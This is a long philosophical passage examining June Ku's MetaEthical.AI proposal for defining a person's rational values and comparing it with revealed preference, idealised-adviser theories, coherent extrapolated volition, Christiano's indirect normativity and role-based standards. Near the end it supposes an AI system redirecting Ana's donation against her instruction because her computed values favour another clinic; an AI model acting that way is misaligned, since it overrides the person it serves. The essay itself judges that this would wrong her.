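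A grouping that passes also gives a shorter description. With two possible inputs, news or no news, the physical model has 8 × 2 = 16 transitions, while the description in terms of leanings has 2 × 2 = 4. Ku's compression requirement favours shorter descriptions of this kind. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), she traced this part of the theory to David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation and to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

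The mapping condition still allows some useless answers. One could treat every physical state as its own decision state, which would predict everything without compressing anything. The compression requirement addresses this. One could also assign every brain state to the same decision state, in which Ana believes and wants nothing. That description would always track the brain and could hardly be shorter, so Ku also requires the algorithm to be ambitious, meaning that it should explain as much of the brain as possible.

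To come out as reasonable, Ana should have probabilities that cohere with one another and fit the causal models she uses. For example, if she thinks donations pay for treatment, she should consider a patient more likely to get treatment once a donation arrives. Her changes of value should also serve her higher-order utility, just as her actions should serve her first-order utility.

So the theory includes higher-order utility because it helps explain the brain. Suppose the model shows that when Ana has time to reflect, she raises the lower of her two weights, whichever it is, and stops once they are equal. A decision algorithm with only a first-order utility function would have to list these shifts one by one, as things that happen to her values. With H included, a short formula covers all of them and makes them reasonable by her own standards. The AI system would attribute H to Ana for these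 reasons, without having to judge whether impartiality is a good standard.

These requirements can conflict. A generous interpreter could find a reason behind each of Ana's mood changes, but only with a much longer algorithm. A very short algorithm might treat some of her real reasoning as noise. Ku wants the algorithm that best satisfies the requirements overall, though a brain may not always determine a unique one.

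A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* raised the more basic worry that Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with perfect physical knowledge, could predict which button a person will press without attributing any beliefs or desires to them. The commenter asked for whom beliefs and desires would be a better explanation of the brain. The commenter would want to tell the demon to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

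Ku needs the decision algorithm to define what Ana values. She doesn't need it for prediction, because her AI system could already predict Ana from the physical model. In Ku's view, a physical state really is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role, and the requirements are meant to specify that role. This position is reasonable, but the commenter still has a point, because Ku, not Ana, chose compression and ambition as the tests. The theory aims to judge Ana's values only by Ana's standards, but it relies on some of Ku's standards to find them.

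### Why Ku stopped working on the criteria directly

Once the AI system has H, it could search for the weights that score highest. Ku originally planned something like this. In the thread under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she explained that she had tried to extract the criteria from the brain and operate on them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy and that "we can only simulate many continuations and aggregate them". A continuation is one possible way a person's mental life could go on from its current state.

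Even Ana's simple formula causes some trouble for the direct method, because all the equal weights from 2 to 8 tie for the top score. Real criteria are likely to cause far more. Some may apply only in certain situations, or only once a person has changed her mind about something else. They may also apply to each other. Ku compares a criterion that loses out in this process to a prima facie reason, one that counts in favour of something until other reasons overrule it. To work out which criteria would lose without running the brain, an AI system would have to know how that particular brain applies its criteria and what it does when they tie. Running the brain is a more obvious way to find out.

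Ku still seems sympathetic to the direct method. In 2021 a commenter asked her to compare her design with Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal for indirect normativity, in which the AI system's goal is whatever a specified process of human reflection would arrive at. Ku objected that Christiano's proposal simulates the entire person, biases included, so the simulated people might stagnate, go subtly insane, or turn into someone else. She thought it would be cleaner to understand normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that than from "the entire, contradictory kludgy mess of a human brain".

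That is hard to reconcile with the specification Ku had published two years earlier, which also simulates whole brains forward in time. The two designs differ in that her AI system doesn't treat the simulated people's conclusions as final, and gives less weight to those who have reasoned badly or drifted. But the same mess goes into both designs, so her advantage over Christiano depends on how well the weights filter it.

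### Weighing the continuations

In the final specification, the AI system simulates all possible continuations of the agent and applies a social welfare function to their utility functions. A social welfare function is a rule that combines several utility functions into one ranking. Economists usually apply it to the members of a society, whereas Ku applies it first to the many people that one person might become. She calls this a parliamentary procedure. The members have unequal votes, which depend on the following:

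- Optimality of prescriptions: how well the higher-order decisions in a continuation satisfy the agent's higher-order criteria.
- Agential identity: how free the continuation is from distortion, that is, from changes in value with any other cause.
- Likelihood: how probable it is that the agent's life would go that way.

To simulate how Ana's brain would develop, the AI system must place her in some circumstances, and these influence her in ways unrelated to her criteria. After enough simulated years, her values might no longer be recognizably hers. Giving weight to agential identity is meant to limit this distortion, provided that we can define distortion well enough to measure it.

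The calculation below is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, not Ku's own arithmetic. It uses three continuations of Ana. In the first, she reads about the distant clinic, sees no difference between its patients and those nearby, and ends with a weight of 8 for near patients and 8 for distant ones. In the second, she falls out with her neighbours and stops caring much about near patients, which leaves her with 2 and 2. Her weights are now equal, as her criteria recommend, but the quarrel caused most of the change, so this continuation rates poorly on identity. In the third, she is too busy to reconsider anything and keeps her original 8 and 2, so her values are undistorted but still don't meet her own criteria.

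| | Reads about the clinic | Quarrels with neighbours | Stays busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (near, distant) | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Optimality | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agential identity | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Likelihood | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.243 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Share of the total | 56% | 25% | 19% |

The products add up to 0.431. The weighted mean for a near patient is (0.243 × 8 + 0.108 × 2 + 0.080 × 8) / 0.431, or about 6.5. For a distant patient it is (0.243 × 8 + 0.108 × 2 + 0.080 × 2) / 0.431, or about 5.4. Ana's $100 treats one near patient or three distant ones, so giving it to the distant clinic has the higher total value, about 16 compared with 6.5.

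Multiplying the three ratings is a simplification, since a zero on any of them gives a continuation no weight, which another rule might not do. Averaging is a bigger simplification, because it treats the 8s and 2s in different continuations as amounts on a common scale, as if something else, say a holiday, were worth the same to Ana in all of them. Ku's initial version works with ordinal utility functions, which record only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. The distant clinic also wins if the continuations vote instead, because the first two rank it higher and together hold 81% of the votes.

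However, although the procedure favours continuations that meet Ana's criteria, the averaged values can meet those criteria less well than most of the continuations do. The average weights of 6.5 and 5.4 belong to none of the three continuations, and they score about −3.6 by Ana's higher-order utility, while 8 and 8 or 2 and 2 would score −3. The average scores lower because the busy continuation has made the two weights unequal again. Taking the values of the continuation with the highest product would avoid this, but then a tiny change in the ratings could switch the answer to a quite different set of values. Ku accepts the compromise of averaging, which seems sensible if no single simulated life deserves enough trust to determine the answer alone.

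Likelihood is harder to defend. It is useful because without it a vast number of freakish continuations could outweigh the ordinary ones. But suppose Ana's job becomes so demanding that the busy continuation has a likelihood of 0.96 and the other two have 0.02 each, while the other ratings stay the same. The weighted means are now about 7.8 and 2.5, and the near clinic wins by 7.8 to 7.4. Ana's criteria haven't changed, and she would still reach the same conclusions if she thought about it. She is only less likely to think about it, and that shouldn't change her *rational* values.

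If we rate the busy continuation more strictly for optimality, at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the distant clinic wins again, by about 13 to 7. In general, the optimality ratings have to fall steeply enough that many likely but unreflective continuations can't outweigh a few good ones. How steeply they fall therefore affects the result about as much as anything in Ana's mind does.

### From a person's concepts to the world

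The result so far ranks outcomes as Ana represents them, and her brother Ben may represent the same outcomes quite differently. Before combining their rankings, Ku's AI system replaces each person's concepts with whatever they refer to in the world. Ku calls the resulting function an *extensional* rational utility function.

This step relies on an account of reference that begins with sensations. A sensation refers to its own occurrence, and a thinker builds other contents by combining sensations logically and causally. Ku holds that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex system refers to outside things if a content like "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains its reasoning better than "this sensory state" does. Ana's reasoning meets this condition. If she learned that a clinic's cheerful newsletter was a forgery, she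 would no longer think her money well spent, however pleasant the newsletter had been to read, because her desire is about the patients who were supposed to have caused the news.

The commenter who brought up Laplace's demon also doubted this and used a thermostat to explain why. A metal strip bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell whether the device works towards a warmer or a cooler room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter argued that desires are similar. An AI system that first met humans with electrodes in their pleasure centres might decide that humans value certain brain states, while one that first met them in their ancestral environment might decide that they value nutritious food, although the brains are much the same.

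Ku replied by separating two parts of meaning, a term's intension and the things it refers to. The intension is roughly a function that gives, for each possible world, the things the term would refer to there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to exactly the same animals, but they have different intensions. On Ku's view, the intension depends only on what goes on in the brain, and the surroundings then determine which things the term refers to. Her AI system would extract the intension from Ana's decision algorithm and apply it to the model of the world.

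This seems right for Ana and the forged newsletter, but much depends on getting the description right. Suppose Ana thinks of distant patients as "the people who wrote these letters", and the clinic's fundraisers wrote them. Taken literally, that description would make her values about the fundraisers. A fuller account of her reasoning would presumably show that she means the sick people the letters describe, since she would ask about them if she found out who wrote the letters. An AI system that relied on the first description would serve the fundraisers instead of the patients.

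### Combining people

Ku describes the final social welfare function as something like a centre of gravity between everyone's extensional rational utility functions. Translation has given Ana and Ben a common list of outcomes but not a common unit of utility.

Suppose Ben's rational values are 10 for the near clinic and 6 for the distant one. Ana's, from the example above, are 6.5 and about 16.1. The totals are 16.5 for the near clinic and about 22.1 for the distant one. But Ben's values could just as well be 30 and 18, since multiplying all his numbers by 3 doesn't change any choice he would make, even between gambles. The near clinic then has the higher total, 36.5 to about 34.1.

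Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons between people make sense. If they don't, we can argue for one outcome over another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, which can't settle Ana and Ben's disagreement about the clinics. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) develops a middle position in which only some comparisons between people's mental and physical states are possible. He shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the choice to a fairly small set of options. The AI system in Ku's construction has complete models of both brains, so it would be unusually well placed to make such rough comparisons, although Ku would still have to specify which features of a brain count.

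Ordinal utility functions avoid the problem, because Ben ranks the near clinic first no matter what he multiplies his numbers by. This is a good reason to start with them, but they have drawbacks too.

### Gambles and duplicate outcomes

A reader of the Berkeley summary pointed out that Ku's social welfare function ranks outcomes without assigning them numbers, and asked how the AI system would choose between the median outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst.

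A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. The near clinic's experimental programme, for example, has an equal chance of treating three patients or none. By the averaging rule, Ana should prefer it to one sure treatment if treating three patients is worth 24 to her, but not if it is worth only 14. Both sets of numbers rank three patients first, one second and none last, so the ranking can't distinguish them. This is a serious gap in a goal function, because an AI system that acts in the real world almost never knows what its actions will lead to.

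Ku accepted the objection in the thread under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, and said she would probably have to make the ordinal utility functions range over lotteries instead of only outcomes. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. Ana would then rank the programme against the sure treatment directly, and her ranking would include her attitude to risk.

The change is an improvement, but it is also a big change, because Ana's three outcomes yield infinitely many lotteries, one for every way of dividing the probability among them. The social welfare function must now find a compromise between rankings of all these lotteries. The compromise must also be coherent. If it ranked one lottery above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, the AI system would have no best option. Majority voting can produce such cycles even when every voter is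 consistent.

The same reader made a further objection, that the compromise depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If everyone agrees that two outcomes are really the same, treating them as one changes the relative distances between people's rankings. An invented case shows how much damage this can do. One common way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of outcomes that they put in opposite orders, and the compromise is then the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's. Suppose a hundred people rank three uses for a sum of money:

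| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | near clinic | museum | distant clinic |
| 35 | museum | distant clinic | near clinic |
| 25 | distant clinic | near clinic | museum |

The order (near clinic, museum, distant clinic) disagrees with the ranking of each of the other 60 people on two pairs, for a total of 120 disagreements. The next best order (museum, distant clinic, near clinic) has 130, so the money goes to the near clinic.

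Now someone lists the distant clinic twice, once for payment by cheque and once for payment by bank transfer, though nobody cares how the money gets there. Every disagreement about the distant clinic now counts double, so the order that used to win totals 205, and the one with the museum on top totals 195. The museum gets the money although nobody has changed their mind.

Ku answered that her initial version takes the ontology of the world (the list of things and outcomes in it) as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI system's own model. This is consistent with her other assumptions but doesn't remove the difficulty. An accurate model could still represent payment by cheque and payment by transfer as two outcomes, since they are physically different. The construction needs either a rule for merging outcomes that nobody distinguishes or a social welfare function that is unaffected by such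 duplicates. The average in Ana's example is unaffected by them, but it requires the common unit that rankings were meant to avoid.

### What a computer could run

Ku wrote the whole construction as a program before she described it in prose. She used setlX, a little-known language whose basic operations are those of set theory, partly because a compiler would check her definitions for errors. One reader of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to implement, and pointed to the step that maps each brain to its rational self's values. Ku asked the reader to name a specific function that could not be computed. The only one she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No general procedure can calculate it, but she thought a finite approximation could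 take its place.

The rest should be computable, she said, though its complexity "may be super-duper exponentially exponential". The toy brain's three cells have eight states, which can be sorted into two groups in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Twenty cells have about a million states, and the number of ways to sort those into two groups has more than 300,000 digits. Searching through every possible mapping is therefore hopeless for twenty cells, let alone for the tens of billions in a human brain.

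Testing was correspondingly limited. When Ku discussed the work in 2019, about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, and these were generally the easier ones, tested on simple cases. She expected the untested parts to contain many bugs, most of them minor. Early in the work, she said, parts that had looked straightforward turned out to need more philosophy. Later she found only technical gaps, and eventually she stopped finding even those. This is some evidence that the definitions fit together, but weaker evidence that they are the right ones. For example, a social welfare function that ranks only outcomes can run without errors and still be unable to guide a decision involving gambles.

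Ku calls her work a scaffold in which someone who disagrees with one component could substitute a different philosophical theory. She has also said that a scaled-down AI system would use heuristics and make its best guess from many kinds of data about people, without scanning their brains. In her view, the system would still need an accurate concept of what it was guessing at, which the construction is supposed to supply.

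The 2021 talk focused less on technical details and more on the intuitions behind the project. As of July 2026, Ku's forum profile listed no later release of the code or the outline, so it listed no version that included the utility functions over lotteries she had said she would need.

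## Why define rational values this way rather than by choices, wants or ideal advice?

An AI system could find out what Ana wants by watching where she gives, by asking her, or by working out what a better-informed Ana would advise. Each is simpler than simulating every way her life could continue, so Ku needs a reason to think these methods would identify the wrong thing.

She starts from the complexity of human values. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she says that leaving out a single dimension of what people care about could lead to very bad outcomes. She therefore considers a theory of what makes something a value more promising than a list of ethical principles. This strategy is usually called indirect normativity. One example, from the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page, is to specify an AI system's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised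 conditions. This example doesn't specify what those conditions are or what makes them ideal.

Ku's case for using higher-order criteria is scattered over several discussions. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People's choices and conscious wants contain mistakes by standards that the same people apply when they reflect.
2. Those standards are what people consult when they decide what to value.
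3. A person ought to value what her own standards for values support.
4. So an AI system that is to serve her should aim at the values her standards support, not at her present choices or wants.

People clearly fall short of their own standards, as Ana and the unwilling addict do, but some of Ku's evidence shows only that they fall short of other people's. Ku says that even the most virtuous people in history turn out, in hindsight, to have had glaring moral flaws. That judgment relies on later people's standards. A slaveholder who professed that all men are equal was mistaken by his own standards, but another may have sincerely believed in natural ranks and had no standard that counted against the belief. His values would have been no better, but they would not have been mistaken in the sense the argument requires. Ku expects people's criteria to overlap a good deal, so she might hope that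 his would have led him to condemn slavery if he had reasoned well enough, but that is a guess about his psychology.

Ku grants that reasoning from fundamental norms is only one cause of people's moral views. In the discussion of her 2021 talk, a commenter suggested that status games (competition for social standing) play a big part, and asked what would happen if those games made people want to stop further reflection from changing their moral views. Ku replied that her theory avoids such distortions and follows the paths on which people reason correctly.

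This works if the wish to freeze is merely a want, but it could also be a standard. Ana's reluctance to remake herself is a mild version of such a standard. If a status game had made that reluctance strong enough to keep her at V1, correct reasoning from her criteria would preserve the game's effect. Ku therefore has to assume that people's standards are less corrupted than their wants, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the fact that people consult their standards.

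The claim about what a person *ought* to value is the most open to dispute of the four, and it is easier to judge after looking at the alternatives.

### Watching what people choose

Revealed preferences are preferences an observer infers from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea from economics into machine learning, where common methods of learning from human behaviour and feedback rely on it. Because people are inconsistent, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but make random errors. In the most common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer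 to always choosing the best option.

Suppose Ana makes a hundred gifts of $100, each to a near or a distant clinic. V1 assigns 8 to the near clinic and 6 to the distant one, so with β = 1 the probability that she picks the near clinic is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88. She therefore gives to the near clinic about 88 times. An observer who fits the model to this record will conclude that she values the near clinic more and that the 12 or so gifts to the distant one were mistakes. By the weights her criteria favour, the gifts to the near clinic were the mistakes, and seeing another thousand gifts would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

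The record also fits a description in which the two clinics have values of −8 and −6 and β is −1. The products are again 8 and 6, so the predictions are identical, but now Ana dislikes treating patients, especially near ones, and usually picks whatever she dislikes more. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simpler models is not enough to exclude anti-rational descriptions like this one.

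Ku's compression requirement would have the same problem on its own, but her AI system also looks inside the brain and must interpret the person as being as reasonable as the facts permit. However, the second addition is an assumption about people that no amount of observation could establish.

### Wanting to want

Asking Ana would be better than watching her, because she could say that she regrets her partiality. David Lewis based a theory of value on attitudes of this kind in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). A thoughtful addict may desire his drugged daze without valuing it, so Lewis proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. On his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis meant imagining it as fully as possible.

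Lewis's account is close to Ku's, and for Ana it may give the same answer. She wants to want the good of distant patients as much as that of near ones, and vividly imagining both clinics would probably strengthen that wish. But Lewis starts from particular desires about desires. As Ana's case showed earlier, weights of 1 and 9 would satisfy a bare wish to favour the distant clinic just as well as equal weights would. Lewis also idealises only her acquaintance with the options, so if she pictured everything perfectly and still had confused or conflicting second-order desires, his account would leave them as they were.

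Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), that philosophers who base reasons on desires have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires instead of whichever desire is stronger. If a desire has authority just because it is a desire, being about another desire shouldn't give it more. Ku can answer this objection better than Lewis can, because she doesn't base the authority of criteria on their being about other attitudes. On her account, criteria have authority over values because Ana reasons from them when deciding what to value, just as she reasons from her wants when deciding where to send the money.

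### Advice from a better-informed self

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton proposes that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning about means and ends. In another 1986 paper, he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

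Railton's formula corrects mistakes about facts, but Ana's problem doesn't come from ignorance. Even if she knew everything about both clinics, she could still have weights of 8 and 2. If the informed Ana judged by those weights, she would want her present self to keep them, for the same reason that a realistic agent protects its utility function. But she would want her present self to adopt equal weights if she judged by her criteria. Railton's formula doesn't settle whether the advice should come from her weights or her criteria.

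Full information may also be more than one mind can use. Sobel argued in 1994 that living one kind of life can leave a person unable to appreciate another, so no single adviser could fairly compare all the lives a person could lead. Ku can partly avoid this problem by simulating one continuation of Ana who spends years at the distant clinic and another who stays at home, then combining their values without requiring one mind to experience both lives.

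In *The Moral Problem*, Smith required more of the adviser. He argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that being fully rational includes making her desires more coherent and unified. This adviser could object to Ana's partiality. But Smith has decided that coherence is an improvement, whereas in Ku's theory it matters only if Ana's own criteria favour it.

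In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) now derives more from the idea of an adviser. He begins with Bernard Williams's account, on which people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were free of ignorance, error and means-end irrationality. Williams leaves intrinsic desires unchanged because he considers them neither rational nor irrational. Smith argues that this is inconsistent. An ideal agent has the greatest possible capacities to know the world and realise her desires, and she would keep them if things were slightly different. Her capacities now depend on what she did earlier, so they would be fragile if she merely happened not to want to deceive or obstruct her later self. An ideal agent must therefore want agents to have such capacities and want not to interfere with their use. Smith extends the argument to other people, because her capacities depend on them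 in the same way.

If this is right, every ideal adviser recommends some help and non-interference, whatever her advisee cares about. Smith could then criticise the man whose settled standard is that values should pay well, which Ku can't do. But the argument relies heavily on robustness. A defender of Williams can say that an agent who knows everything relevant and gets what she wants is exercising her capacities perfectly, even if she would have lost those capacities had she wanted something else.

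### Letting people reflect

Two proposals from AI safety use a process of reflection as the adviser. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, under which an AI system would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would act where people's extrapolated wishes converge.

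The phrase about the people we wished we were expresses a higher-order standard, since it refers to what people think of themselves. The other changes are not obviously improvements by anyone's own standards. Growing up together might make people agree because they had reasoned well or because they had become used to each other, and Yudkowsky didn't offer a procedure for telling which.

The extrapolation may not converge even for one person. Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), takes seriously the possibility that reflection diverges, so that a person's final values depend on whether she had a cup of coffee first or on the order in which she met the arguments. Ku's procedure would still give her an answer, because it combines her continuations, but the answer might be a compromise that she wouldn't reach in any of them, like Ana's averaged weights.

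In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) defines an AI system's goal as whatever utility function one simulated person would specify after reflecting in a protected environment, with as much time and computing power as they wanted. They could use the computer to study philosophy, or to simulate other people and consult them. As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

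The commenter who raised status games preferred Christiano's design because it is more agnostic about metaethics, and said that Ku's stronger assumptions were not very convincing. Wei Dai's list of alternatives helps explain the appeal of agnosticism. There may be facts about what everyone should value, or only facts about how to turn messy drives and intuitions into consistent preferences, or neither. Christiano's simulated person can investigate which of these is true and answer accordingly. Ku has to be right in advance, because her AI system will look for values that satisfy people's own criteria even if the truth about value is different.

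Ku replied that mechanisms for correcting a simulated person's biases were like "epicycles trying to correct for garbage input". She also would not trust any human's morality with stakes this high, and thought that aligning a superintelligent system would take "superhuman performance on ethics". She somewhat sympathized with the worry that a built-in metaethical theory might be brittle. To address it, she proposed checking whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory and, ideally, giving the AI system a theory that could correct itself.

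Ku's point about biases holds if her weights filter them out well. The commenter has the stronger argument about agnosticism. Christiano's simulated person could read Ku's work and accept her theory, but an AI system running Ku's theory could not reject it without the self-correcting part, which she describes as for an ideal world. To build that part, she would have to specify how a system should do philosophy when its starting assumptions are in doubt. That kind of philosophy looks much like the open-ended reflection Christiano leaves to his simulated person.

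| View | What it starts from | What it idealises |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Choices | Nothing, apart from removing noise |
| Lewis | Desires to desire | Imaginative acquaintance with the options |
| Railton | Desires for one's actual self | Information and means-end reasoning |
| Smith in 1994 | Desires for one's actual self | Information, reasoning and coherence |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone's wishes | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared growth |
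| Christiano | One person's conclusions | Time, computing power and surroundings |
| Ku | Higher-order criteria | How well values satisfy the criteria, without distortion |

### Why idealise at all?

Every view in the table except revealed preference relies on the attitudes people would have if they were changed in some way. David Enoch challenged this practice in "Why Idealize?" (2005). His criticism is aimed at theories in which people's attitudes *make* things valuable, rather than merely detecting value that was already there.

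Enoch compares idealising to looking after a watch. Charging the batteries makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and you would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, if Ana's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires first. A theorist who says that the improved desires are more reliable seems to admit that they track something independent of them.

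Sobel sets out three other answers that Enoch considers. The first is that idealised desires give more plausible verdicts. Enoch replies that a theory needs some further rationale, since many different theories could match those verdicts. The second draws on Lewis's point that people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values independent of their desires. The third openly revises the ordinary idea of value, keeping as much of it as possible and dropping the rest. Enoch concedes that his objection doesn't defeat this version. Sobel observes that this concession matters a good deal because many leading defenders of idealisation, including Lewis and Railton, present their theories in that spirit. Ku could accept the third answer too, since she allows that people may have to revise their concept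 of "ought".

Sobel also thinks that Enoch missed the obvious rationale for idealising, that an idealised person understands more accurately what she is choosing between. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps ensure that she is responding to the ice cream itself, but they don't presuppose a correct flavour that her liking has to match. Her liking is still what makes a flavour her favourite. Sobel adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose full information, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again objected that these theories privilege some of our responses over others.

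Sobel's rationale seems to me sound as far as information is concerned.

It covers Lonnie's milk, but not Smith's demand for coherence or Yudkowsky's shared growth. It also doesn't help with Ana's weights, since she might understand both clinics perfectly and still be partial.

Higher-order criteria also give a reason to change the weights. Whether V2 meets Ana's criteria better than V1 doesn't depend on what she concludes, since she could misjudge the gap between her weights or stop thinking halfway. Her reflection can therefore reach a right or wrong answer, which is a reason to improve it, just as we charge a watch so that it shows the right time. But her own attitudes determine the right answer, so a theorist can say this without believing in values that are independent of what people care about. The standard of improvement is also Ana's, not the theorist's, although Ku's procedure for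 weighing continuations includes some of Ku's own standards.

Enoch can repeat his challenge about the criteria themselves. If H makes an answer right for Ana, we so far have no reason to improve H. A theorist who leaves everyone's criteria alone must accept those of the man who thinks that values should pay well, while one who idealises them must explain what the improved criteria are more reliable about. Ku assesses criteria by one another, which helps only if those assessments have some authority of their own. She explains better than her rivals why Ana's *values* should change, but has no obvious advantage in explaining why Ana's criteria should.

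### From "she would endorse it" to "she ought to value it"

Suppose Ana's criteria support V2. Then it is trivially true that she ought to hold V2, if "ought" means "ought by her own standards". Ku's argument is interesting only if that sense of "ought" is the one that matters, and Ku thinks it is. In the thread under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she wrote that for the most part she doesn't believe in norms universal to all agents, though she expects human norms to overlap because people share an evolutionary history.

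One way to defend this is through a theory of what the word "ought" refers to. Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, argue that one kind of inference from theories of reference to ethical conclusions fails to transmit justification, meaning that the premises may be true and entail the conclusion without giving anyone new grounds for believing it. This could happen with Ku's theory, which implies that the man who wants his values to pay ought to value whatever pays. Anyone who finds this absurd will count it against the theory, so their confidence in the theory already depends on their ethical views. Ku could accept this and treat the theory as a hypothesis that people should test against their ethical judgments, but then she can't use it to overrule those judgments as easily as she might like.

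A related difficulty comes from evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them unreliable. Dale and Saad discuss these arguments in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* and say that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Ku would agree that present preferences are a poor target. But natural selection presumably shaped people's criteria too, and the shared history that leads her to expect agreement could also have given people the same faults.

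Agreement within one person's mind is not much more reassuring. Ku guesses unofficially that human criteria amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, the state John Rawls described in which a person has adjusted her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. Smith, citing Kelly and McGrath, objects that people can start out confident of abhorrent judgments and may still hold them when they reach equilibrium. If Ku's guess is right, the sincere believer in natural ranks could have rational values that are coherent but appalling.

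In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts more generally that idealisation can provide a privileged and authoritative standard of value unless some strong empirical assumptions hold. The version of idealisation he favours mostly reduces to the observations that people can make instrumental mistakes about what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and hypothetical people. Ku can reply that Ana doesn't choose to give her criteria authority, because she uses them to make such choices. But Ana would still have to decide whether to defer to a simulation that applied them on her behalf, and Carlsmith's observation about choosing authority describes that decision well.

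Even if a person's rational values determine what she ought to do, it doesn't follow that AI systems should serve those values. Suppose Ana tells an AI system to donate her $100 to the near clinic, but her averaged values from the earlier example favour the distant one. If the system redirected the money, most people would think it had wronged her, even if she ought to have given differently. Ku could answer that Ana's rational values probably include running her own life, so a system that served them would follow her instruction. That is probably true of most people, but it makes Ana's control over her own money depend on whether the procedure gives that result for her.

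### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would begin with what Ana is entitled to expect of an assistant. They reject preferences as the foundation of alignment, an approach they call preferentist. They attribute four claims to it: people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

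Critics of preference-based alignment argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. They add that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values have no common measure, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. When a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is also unclear what alignment with them would mean.

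Ku agrees with part of this. Her criteria represent the reasons behind preferences, and she designed her theory for people whose values change. But she represents the criteria with a utility function too. Ana's H trades fairness against change at a fixed rate of one half. Without such a rate, Ana could say only that V2 is fairer and that V1 involves less change, not that either is better overall. For cases like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest partial orderings, which leave some options unranked. Ku could perhaps build them into her scaffold, but it would then sometimes give no answer.

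They propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to each system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. There would be many systems, each following the norms agreed for it, rather than one powerful system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

This approach has clear advantages over Ku's. Nobody has to simulate a brain, people can inspect and dispute the standards, and they can cooperate without first agreeing about what is valuable. Its weak point is the negotiation, because the negotiators bring their present values and their present views about who counts as a stakeholder. A society of slaveholders might have agreed on standards that ignored the people they enslaved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for normative judgments rather than bare preferences, which should help,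 but people's judgments can also fall short of their own standards.

The two proposals also suit different situations. A role standard works best where a system has a limited job and people can still correct it. It gives much less guidance to a system powerful enough to determine the future, which is the case Ku has in mind. For Ana's $100, the role standard seems better. A good assistant might first mention that the same sum would treat three people at the distant clinic, but it would send the money to the near one as she asked.

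## How can a reasoned change of values be told from a distortion?

An assistant that mentions the cheaper clinic gives Ana a fact, but an assistant can also change what she values. It might argue for impartiality, or it might show her so many touching photographs of distant patients that she stops thinking about her neighbours. Either could lead her to V2. Ku has to distinguish the two cases because her definition of rational values excludes unrelated distortion.

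### A test of causes

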